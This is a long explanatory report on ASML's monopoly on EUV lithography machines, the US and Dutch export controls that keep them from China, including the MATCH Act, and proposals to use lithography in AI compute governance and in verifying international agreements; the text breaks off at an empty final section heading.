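# ASML's EUV lithography monopoly as a chokepoint in AI compute governance

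## What is EUV lithography, and why do AI chips depend on one company?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run large AI systems. ASML, a company in Veldhoven, the Netherlands, makes every EUV machine on the market. EUV lithography is therefore a chokepoint, meaning a step in a supply chain with very few suppliers and no ready substitute. Governments already treat it as one. The Netherlands, for example, has not let any EUV machines go to China since 2019.

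### Chips, wafers and fabs

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, the electrical switches a computer uses to calculate, and the wiring that connects them. Chipmakers build dozens or hundreds of chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, then cut them apart. The factory where this happens is called a fab, and the share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield.

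A fab builds a chip in layers. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 divides the work on each layer into seven steps. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. In the lithography step, a machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist. The fab then bakes and develops the resist to fix the pattern, etches away the excess material, sometimes bombards the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist before starting the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

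Lithography determines the size of the smallest feature a fab can print, and therefore how many transistors fit on a chip. Engineers call each generation of chipmaking technology a node and give it a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm", though the number no longer corresponds to any measured length on the chip. Smaller transistors use less energy to switch, so a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity gets more computation from chips made on a newer node. In AI policy, "compute" means both the computing power used to train and run AI systems and the chips that supply it.

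### Inside an EUV machine

To make EUV light, a generator ejects 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and a high-powered laser hits each one twice, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The first hit shapes the droplet. The second vaporises it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described three hits in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, with two to shape the tin and a third to make it glow.

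Nearly everything absorbs light at 13.5 nm, including air and glass. The beam therefore has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses curved mirrors where older machines use lenses. One mirror collects the light from the plasma, and others shape the beam and send it to the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. An EUV mask is also a mirror, with absorbing material wherever the pattern should stay dark. A last set of mirrors shrinks the reflected image and focuses it on the wafer.

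Each mirror consists of many alternating films of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even a good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent remains after ten reflections. The machine therefore needs a very powerful light source, and the source's power strongly affects how many wafers the machine can expose in an hour. The mirrors must also be very smooth. CSET writes that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be no more than a millimetre tall.

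The machine prints one 26 by 33 mm rectangle at a time. The stages holding the mask and the wafer move rapidly in opposite directions while the light scans across, then the wafer shifts and the scan begins again, dozens of times per wafer. Patel put the acceleration at around nine times that of gravity. Successive layers must line up to within about 3 nm, an alignment engineers call overlay. Errors from the separate parts add up, so most moving parts have to be accurate to less than 1 nm. The machine completes one pass when it has covered the whole wafer once.

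### Immersion DUV and multi-patterning

The older alternative is the immersion DUV machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and keeps a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. ASML and Nikon, of Japan, make these machines, and Chinese production began in 2026. A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion allows a comparison with EUV:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure a machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ reflects what engineers can gain by tuning the process. If k₁ is 0.3 throughout, an immersion DUV machine (NA 1.35) can print features as small as about 43 nm. ASML's standard EUV machine, the NXE (NA 0.33), reaches about 12 nm, and its newer "high-NA" model, the EXE (NA 0.55), reaches about 7 nm. EUV light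 has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but the standard EUV machine's features are only about three and a half times smaller because its mirrors gather light less well than a lens in water.

Fabs can use multi-patterning, exposing one layer several times, to print features finer than a single DUV exposure allows. If lines are too close together to print at once, a fab can put every second line on one mask and the rest on another, then expose the wafer with each in turn. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, produced its first 7 nm chips this way, without EUV. But every extra exposure requires another mask and more processing, and adds another chance of misalignment, so yield tends to fall. EUV lets a fab print many of those layers in one exposure.

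ASML says DUV machines still print most of the layers in microchips. Patel counts about 70 lithography layers on a 3 nm wafer, about 20 of which use EUV.

AI chips can be made without EUV, but each unit of compute then takes more silicon and more electricity. In an interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that if EUV machines ran short, the industry could fall back on its 7 nm fabs. He pointed out that at equal numerical precision Nvidia's 7 nm A100 chip has about a third of the speed of its later B100, and that part of the difference comes from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could copy. Dylan Patel replied that the gap is much wider in practice, because large models run on many chips at once (the Chinese company DeepSeek served one of its models from 160). Data move at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip but only at about one terabyte a second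 between chips. Spreading the same work over more and weaker chips sends more data across the slow links, which takes more time and power. He allowed that demand could grow so strong that companies would use the weaker chips anyway.

### How ASML became the only maker

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first EUV images in 1986. American national laboratories took up the technique soon afterwards. In 1997 Intel led a group of chipmakers in founding EUV LLC, a consortium that paid three of those laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia) to solve the basic problems of light sources, mirrors and masks. Because the research took place in government laboratories, the US government had a say in who could license the results.

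Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that then dominated lithography along with ASML, wanted access. The US government refused because members of Congress objected to giving taxpayer-funded research to American industry's strongest foreign competitors. It admitted ASML, a smaller, Dutch company that promised to do research and manufacturing in the United States. The other licensee was Silicon Valley Group, the last major American maker of advanced lithography machines. ASML bought it in 2001 and became the only machine-maker with rights to the consortium's work.

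The licence only partly explains the monopoly. Nikon and Canon continued EUV research in Japan, and Nikon built a full test machine in the late 2000s, but neither company ever sold one for production. The light source stayed too weak for years, costs kept rising, and the 2008 financial crisis hit both firms, while ASML persisted. In 2012 ASML persuaded its three biggest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, to buy 23 percent of its shares and put €1.38 billion into its research. ASML introduced the NXE line in 2013 and shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, more than thirty years after Kinoshita's images.

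CSET inferred from this history that Nikon and Canon would make an EUV machine if they could, because they have decades of experience in lithography and the machine would earn them billions. The argument is stronger now, because the market has grown severalfold and neither company has returned to it. A newcomer would also have to catch up with ASML while ASML continued to improve its machines. ASML's *Financial performance* puts research and development costs at €4.7 billion in 2025, up 9 percent on the year before, and that money goes into the next EUV models as well as the current ones.

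### The suppliers behind ASML

ASML designs and assembles the machine but depends on other firms for parts that nobody else can make. Carl Zeiss, in Germany, supplies the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, supplies the carbon dioxide laser that hits the tin. The light source comes from Cymer, in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013 after delays in developing the source held up the whole project. The stage that carries the mask comes from Connecticut, where Silicon Valley Group had its lithography business. These American sites give the US government a legal basis for restricting exports of a Dutch product.

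ASML's supply chain therefore has its own chokepoints. Patel estimated that each machine needs about 18 mirrors, so making 60 machines a year takes a little over a thousand mirrors, a quantity he called artisanal. He guessed that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people on this work, all of them highly specialised. ASML counts 5,100 suppliers, and Patel's figure of more than ten thousand also includes the suppliers' suppliers. ASML builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then reassembles and retests it, which takes many months. For these reasons, neither ASML nor a would-be competitor can raise output quickly, however much money is available.

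### Rival methods

Engineers have tried several other ways to print fine features. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which presses a patterned template into soft resist and needs no EUV light. When it launched the product in 2023, Canon said it could print lines fit for the 5 nm node. But because the template touches the wafer, a stray particle can damage both, templates wear out, and it is hard to align one layer with the next at the speed a processor fab needs. Electron beams can draw finer lines than EUV, and mask-makers rely on them, but they draw a pattern piece by piece, which is far too slow for making wafers in bulk. X-ray lithography received substantial research funding in the 1980s and 1990s but did not reach mass production. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, revived the idea in October 2025 with a light source based on a particle accelerator, and said it aimed to produce chips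 in volume in 2028.

Chipmakers do not seem to be waiting for any of these. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), some ASML customers had asked by October about placing orders for 2029 and 2030.

### How many machines does a gigawatt of AI take?

Companies now measure AI data centres by the electricity they draw. A large project may draw a gigawatt, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. Patel calculated how much EUV capacity is needed to supply one gigawatt of data centres with Nvidia's Rubin processors, the generation Nvidia planned to release in late 2026.

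He began with the wafers. A gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the working memory that sits beside the processors. Each 3 nm wafer needs about 20 EUV passes:

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. Patel did not break down that second part, but it implies about five passes for each memory wafer. He then assumed that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

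75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Two million divided by 590,000 is 3.4, which Patel rounded to three and a half, so three and a half machines working for a year can do the EUV work for one gigawatt of AI chips. He priced the machines at $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre, and they remain in use for many years afterwards.

The wafer counts, passes, hourly rate and running time are all Patel's own estimates. The hourly rate matters most. ASML rates its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, at 220 wafers an hour, nearly three times Patel's figure. At that speed, with everything else unchanged, a gigawatt would take 1.2 machines. Fabs don't reach the rated speed, because they often expose wafers for longer than the rating assumes and because many machines in use are older and slower. The true number of machines per gigawatt is probably between 1.2 and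 Patel's estimate. If it is near 1.2, restricting access to the machines would limit AI compute less, because ten machines in a fully equipped fab could support eight or nine gigawatts of new chips a year instead of three.

Patel also estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he expected them to have about 700 by the end of the decade. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if none were used to make chips for phones and personal computers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of that capacity.

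### Output and prices

Published figures for ASML's EUV output differ mainly because they count different things.

| Year | Machines | Source | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | ASML | Machines entered in the accounts as sold: 44 standard, 4 high-NA |
| 2026 | about 65 | ASML (2026) | Capacity to build standard machines only |
| 2026 | about 70 | Patel | EUV machines ASML can make, types not separated |
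| 2026 | 60 | Dwarkesh Patel, in the same interview | EUV machines produced, no source given |
| 2027 | about 85 | ASML | Standard machines only, from a planned 30 percent increase |
| 2027 | about 80 | Patel | EUV machines ASML can make, types not separated |

A handful of high-NA machines would close the gap between ASML's 65 and Patel's 70. His longer-term forecast now looks too low. In March he expected ASML to reach a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. By July ASML was looking into a further 30 percent increase for 2028, which would mean about 110 standard machines that year.

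ASML does not publish a price list, but its sales allow a fair estimate. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives EUV system sales of €11.6 billion for 2025, up 39 percent. That averages about €240 million for each of 48 machines, compared with about €190 million in 2024. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, the company attributed the growth to more machines and to significantly higher prices, since most of the standard machines it sold were the new NXE:3800E. Heise's *Lithography systems* gives €170–200 million for a standard machine and about €350 million for a high-NA one. If the high-NA price is right, the standard machines sold in 2025 averaged about €230 million, so Heise's lower range probably reflects older models. Patel's figure of $300–400 million is higher still, partly because he was looking ahead to 2028.

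ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the extra 30 percent for 2028, as Evertiq reported. ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster. The NXE:3800E exposes 37 percent more wafers an hour than the previous model, and ASML has been bringing 3800E machines already in customers' fabs up to that speed, so the world's EUV capacity is growing faster than the number of machines.

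## How was China's EUV licence withheld, and who controls exports now?

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's EUV machines. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, but the licence expired on 30 June 2019, before ASML had shipped the machine, and the government has not issued another. The Netherlands still decides on EUV exports. Since 2022, American and Dutch restrictions have spread to ASML's better immersion DUV machines, and in December 2026 the US Congress was considering a bill that would let Washington overrule the Dutch on exports of both types.

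### The licence that lapsed

Most of what is publicly known about how the sale fell through comes from a January 2020 Reuters article by Alper, Sterling and Nellis, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. ASML would not name the buyer of the $150 million machine. Nikkei and other outlets identified the buyer as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but neither company confirmed this.

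The reporters' unnamed sources said the American campaign began in 2018, after the Dutch had granted the licence. US officials looked for a way to block the sale outright and held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch, some of them at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, visited the Netherlands in June 2019 and, according to three sources, urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. In public, Pompeo only asked allies not to endanger shared security, and did not mention chip equipment.

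Rutte visited the White House on 18 July. A former US official told Reuters that Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with the Dutch delegation there, and that Rutte received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired ASML's technology. The report may have influenced the decision on renewal, but not the licence's expiry, which had happened eighteen days earlier. The Dutch foreign ministry normally considers a renewal request within eight weeks, a period that ran until late August. Its public licence database showed no new licence in that time.

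The licence's expiry and the American pressure are both on the record. The database documents the expiry, and Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, confirmed in January 2020 that the licence had run out in June 2019 and that ASML had applied for another, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020), a report by the trade site Optics.org. The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed the pressure that same month. "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," he told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, as quoted in DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The accounts of the embassy talks, Pompeo's request to Rutte and the intelligence report all rest on unnamed sources, and Reuters cited only one for the intelligence report. Rutte's office and the foreign ministry declined to discuss the case,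 so the government gave no public reason for its decision.

The licence was Dutch and expired in 2019, though later accounts sometimes describe an American ban or give 2018 as the year of expiry. The Dutch had not formally refused a new licence when Hoekstra spoke, and ASML's application was still with the foreign ministry.

Wennink said the decision would have "zero impact" on ASML's finances, because other customers would take the machine. ASML sold 26 EUV systems in 2019, mostly to the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Xu Hong, warned that politicising trade would damage relations between the two countries.

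### Why the United States could not simply block the sale

EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export restrictions on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Members agree on the list, but each government applies it under its own law, and the arrangement itself cannot grant or refuse a licence. Wennink explained that ASML needed a Dutch licence for this sale because China is not a member. Taiwan is not a member either, and ASML sells EUV machines to TSMC there, so Wassenaar did not oblige the Dutch to refuse China.

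The United States had its own export rules, but they did not cover this machine. Under the US de minimis rule, which is separate from Wassenaar, a product made abroad needs a US export licence if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. In 2019 that share was 25 percent for many high-tech goods going to China, so a $150 million machine would have needed a licence under the rule only if it contained more than $37.5 million of such content. The light source and the mask stage were American, but most of the other parts were European. Two sources told Alper and colleagues that the US Commerce Department had audited the machine, and one said it fell below the threshold.

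A second American rule, the foreign direct product rule, can cover foreign goods regardless of how much American content they have. It can apply if their makers used certain American technology or software, or if the goods come from a plant whose main equipment is a product of that technology. In 2020 the United States used this rule to stop TSMC, which made its chips for the Chinese company Huawei in Taiwan with American tools, from supplying them.

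The Commerce Department chooses which goods, buyers and countries the rule applies to. In December 2024 it wrote a version for chipmaking equipment and exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Washington could withdraw that exemption.

### From EUV to immersion DUV

Without EUV, Chinese fabs bought immersion DUV machines, which were not on the Wassenaar list, and used multi-patterning to make finer chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed broad controls on American equipment for Chinese fabs making advanced chips, which for processors meant roughly the 14 and 16 nm nodes and anything newer. It also barred American citizens and residents from supporting those fabs without a licence, wherever the equipment came from. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but Dutch engineers could still install Dutch machines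 there.

The United States therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan, where Nikon is based, to adopt similar controls. The three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. The Dutch announced their controls in March. From 1 September, a regulation that did not name China required ASML to have a licence to export its most accurate immersion machines outside the European Union.

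The Dutch needed a measure that would separate better immersion machines from worse ones. Modern immersion machines all have nearly the same resolution but differ in overlay, or alignment accuracy. Overlay matters especially in multi-patterning, where a small sideways error between two exposures makes one gap between lines too narrow and the next too wide.

The regulation classifies machines by "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how far a pattern is misaligned with one that the same machine printed earlier. The 2023 rule applied to machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i still needed no Dutch licence. Around the end of 2023, the government partly revoked a licence it had granted for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

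In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to the two older models. It set the de minimis threshold at zero percent for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, if they were going to Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. Under the rule, any amount of controlled American content put such a machine under American jurisdiction. When the rule took effect in November, ASML needed American permission to ship some machines from the Netherlands to China even though they required no Dutch licence.

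This lasted about ten months, until the Netherlands extended its own licensing on 7 September 2024 to machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm. The change returned decisions on the 1970i and 1980i to the Dutch government, so ASML began applying to it for licences for those machines as well.

| ASML machine | Overlay | Dutch licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV (NXE and EXE) | Not used as the test | Yes, already in force by 2018 |
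| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | 1.50 nm or less | Since September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.4 nm | Since September 2024 |
| Less accurate immersion machines | Above 2.4 nm | No |

### The MATCH Act

Sales to China continued under these rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, with over 300 machines now thought to be running. Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner and ten co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the US House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. A bipartisan group of four senators introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April.

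Under the House bill as introduced, American officials would have 60 days to list the chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume at comparable quality. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay", so the 1.50 and 2.4 nm limits would no longer matter. Meanwhile, American diplomats would press the Netherlands, Japan and any other supplier country to adopt matching controls. After 150 days, officials would have to certify to Congress that all these countries had done so. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

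Without that certification, the US government would have to impose the controls itself. It would refuse licences for the listed equipment throughout China, except at existing foreign-owned fabs. It would also prohibit exports of anything within its jurisdiction to fabs making advanced chips and to Chinese equipment makers, and refuse permission for servicing for both. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, spare-part installation, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

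The bill also removes the legal obstacle of 2019. It counts a foreign machine as subject to American control if the machine contains any controlled American content, is a direct product of American technology, or contains a chip presumed to be made with American tools or software. Almost all modern equipment contains such chips, so hardly any lithography machine would fall outside this definition. Officials could also act through suppliers, by restricting what ASML may do with essential American components.

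Baumgartner then offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee session on 22 April. It extends the deadline to 240 days, with a possible waiver of 60 more days, and replaces the policy of denying export licences with a presumption of denial, which leaves some room for exceptions. It requires a licence for servicing but does not directly order officials to refuse one, although a reporting clause seems to imply a presumption of denial there too. The substitute drops the phrase about overlay but still covers a class of lithography equipment with one technical limit removed, apparently the overlay limit. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill that day, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). News reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days.

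Both texts would also affect EUV. The Netherlands now refuses EUV exports to China by its own choice and could in principle allow them. Under the MATCH Act, it would have to keep its controls as strict as the American ones. If the United States found that the Netherlands had relaxed them, it would have to reimpose its own controls within 60 days. Both versions would expire after five years.

### What the bill would cost ASML

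ASML has far more to lose now than in 2019. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and the company expected that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, estimated that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15 percent and operating income by 16–17 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

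Dassen's estimate of 14–15 percent of revenue equals €4.6–4.9 billion on 2025 figures. A month earlier, IO+ had put ASML's revenue from servicing machines in China at only $1–1.5 billion, so Dassen's estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines to Chinese customers. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk in total. JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent in early December, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026).

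Complying with export controls could also put ASML in breach of Chinese law. In 2026 China adopted decrees that allow heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If ASML had promised to maintain a machine in China and the United States prohibited the work, ASML could face penalties in one country or the other.

### The Dutch response

The Dutch government objects above all to the bill's reach into other countries. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the cabinet said it had raised this objection with members of Congress and the US administration. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, made the same case in Washington in June. He argued that export controls work best when countries cooperate "out of conviction", as quoted in NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*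 (2026). The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, hoping to persuade Congress that it was already a reliable partner.

The bill's supporters answer that the two countries have the same interest. John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. But ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that the new curbs would speed up Chinese rivals.

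Dutch opposition hardened in November. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He also accused Washington of a double standard for letting American companies sell some advanced AI chips to China while demanding stricter controls from its allies. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Reuters as reporting that if the bill passed, the Dutch government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would discuss countermeasures with the rest of the EU.

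The immediate dispute was over the US defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year and to which it can attach other measures. Quell wrote that American lawmakers wanted to attach the MATCH Act. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted the minister, Sjoerdsma, as saying that the main priority was to have the act removed, which implies that it had already been attached. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026), the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said on 4 December that the cabinet would write to Congress, as the lower house had also decided to do.

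The act had not become law by 7 December. Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington for two days, and Darroch reported that Congress was due to vote later that month. If the act took effect on 31 December, the bill as introduced would give the Netherlands until 30 May 2027 to match the American controls, and the substitute would give it until 28 August 2027. Washington could grant an extension.

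## How do AI governance researchers propose to use lithography?

Governments have so far used ASML's monopoly to keep machines out of China. AI governance researchers have argued for that policy since at least 2021. They have also proposed counting the machines to estimate or verify how many chips a country can make. A few people have suggested that ASML supply or service only fabs that meet conditions on AI safety.

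### Denial as a way to keep China buying chips

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a CSET brief, makes the fullest case for denying lithography machines to China. Chinese fabs could still buy immersion DUV machines at the time, and Khan proposed that the Netherlands and Japan refuse to sell China either these or EUV machines. China would then have to import its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could decide who received them. They would refuse sales to the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human rights violators, but sell freely for peaceful commercial uses.

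Delaying China's chipmaking would not be enough for foreign governments to keep a say in how China uses its chips, because China would still end up making its own, even if it reached each node a few years late. Exporting countries would keep that say if China had to continue importing chips.

Khan also applied the idea to AI safety. Khan proposed that exporters report who bought AI chips, which types and how many. Governments could then deny chips to developers of military systems and to those whose unsafe or unethical work might start a race to the bottom on safety. Governments would also vet large purchases of cloud computing, because a company can rent chips abroad instead of importing them.

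Lithography suited this plan because each type of machine serves a particular range of nodes, and a fab that cannot get the right one has no reason to buy the rest of the production line. Controls on lithography also required cooperation from only two other governments. The machines are hard to smuggle because they fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's help to install.

Khan thought controls should go further than withholding EUV. If a ban covered only chips at 5 nm and below, the nodes that require EUV, the chips still available to China would cost less than twice as much as 5 nm chips for the same work. Khan estimated that they would cost five times as much under a ban from 16 nm down, and thirteen times as much under a ban from 28 nm down. Khan's brief therefore treats a 5 nm limit as a fallback.

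The argument weakens if exporters also stop selling chips. Khan estimated private Chinese spending on American and allied chips at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with $15 billion in annual state subsidies for China's own chip industry. A general ban on chip sales would shift some of that private spending to Chinese suppliers. Exporters also could no longer use the threat of a ban as leverage, because they would already have imposed it.

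American policy on chip sales has changed repeatedly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recounts that President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sought to restrict access to American chips. President Trump scrapped the rule in May 2025 and has since relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while putting a 25 percent tariff on them. Chinese buyers who cannot predict the next change have good reason to seek domestic suppliers.

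China's dependence would also end if it built the machines itself. CSET estimated in 2021 that a commercial Chinese EUV machine was at least ten years away and might never arrive. Khan warned, however, that a ban on lithography alone could lead China to spend billions a year on closing the gap. At a later discussion reported by CEPA, an American think tank, several participants put China's lag closer to two years than ten, but they were judging chipmaking equipment in general, of which EUV is the hardest part.

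Some recent advocates of denial put more weight on limiting how much compute China has. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, calls lithography tools "an optimal choke point" for that purpose. AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) similarly argues that controlling the machines matters more than controlling any specific chip. Limiting China's compute does not require continued chip sales to China, but ending those sales would give up the influence over Chinese AI developers that Khan wanted.

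### What compute governance takes from EUV

Compute governance covers much more than exports to China. Its standard statement is by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), OpenAI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. They argue that governments can control compute more easily than the data, algorithms and talent that also go into AI, because it has four properties:

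- Detectability: training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, in large data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and measure their performance.
- Supply chain concentration: a few companies dominate several of the steps needed to make AI chips.

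These properties would help governments with visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI, for example through an international register of AI chips. Allocation means changing who gets compute and how much, for example by subsidising it for medical research. Enforcement means preventing or responding to rule violations, for example by building chips that cannot join a cluster above a certain size.

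Sastry and colleagues cite EUV as evidence that the AI chip supply chain is concentrated. They write that TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips and relies critically on EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Because EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop, they argue, newcomers cannot expand the supply quickly. They add in a footnote that some say substitutes for EUV could produce high-end chips at a significant efficiency penalty. Their argument therefore depends on EUV being hard to replace, but not on it being indispensable.

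None of the dozen policy mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues list acts on lithography machines directly. The monopoly mainly helps make other measures reliable. A chip register, for instance, would fail if someone could secretly build a fab and produce unregistered "ghost chips". Sastry and colleagues think this would be very difficult anywhere near the leading edge.

The closest they come to a lithography policy is an annual quota on AI chip production, which would slow AI development in general. They point out that a quota would raise prices, discourage investment in new fabs and turn chipmakers against the policy. Governments also couldn't use it to choose who got the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. A limit on ASML's sales would work like a quota, but more slowly, and would have the same faults.

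### Counting machines

Wasil and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could identify a fab's lithography machines to learn which kinds of chips it can make, and count them to work out the most it could produce.

Dylan Patel's estimates show how loose that ceiling would be. At the speed Patel assumed, one machine could do the EUV work for about 30,000 3 nm wafers a year, but at ASML's rated speed it could do about 87,000. An inspector who wanted a safe upper limit would have to use the higher figure, and might overestimate real output nearly threefold. Sastry and colleagues mention two checks that could help: putting instruments on the fab's equipment and looking for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. Inspectors would also have to count immersion DUV machines, since a fab can make 7 nm AI chips without EUV.

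Most proposals for international AI agreements focus on chips rather than lithography. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, compared eight of these proposals. Seven included a register of chip locations. Only two included export controls on fab equipment, and both of those also included caps on chip production.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the proposal, wants to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would cover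 any cluster with at least the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It argues that monitoring chip production seems feasible because the supply chain would be hard to reproduce in secret and has several narrow points, including ASML's EUV machines.

An agreement could also include a shared list of restricted exports. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which countries would need a licence from an international authority to export AI chips and major components. They doubt that the system could survive if a member later decided to break the agreement. In the case of lithography, a country that left the agreement would keep the machines it already had.

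Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips would be easier to control than existing ones. So few companies make the chips, the memory and the EUV machines that governments could track production, or halt it as a last resort. Existing chips are harder to find. Figures from the research group Epoch AI cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Counting lithography machines might limit estimates of how many chips exist, but it cannot show where they are. The comparison between new and existing chips also leaves out legal and political obstacles, which could stop an agreement well before the technical ones did.

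Efforts to deny China lithography can conflict with efforts to track the machines already there. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has warned that if the company stops servicing its machines in China, it will no longer know where they are or what they are being used for, Domino Theory reported. ASML earns money from that servicing, so Fouquet has an interest in making this argument. But visiting engineers do see the machines, and if those visits stopped, an inspection system would need to get the same information another way.

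### Supplying only compliant fabs

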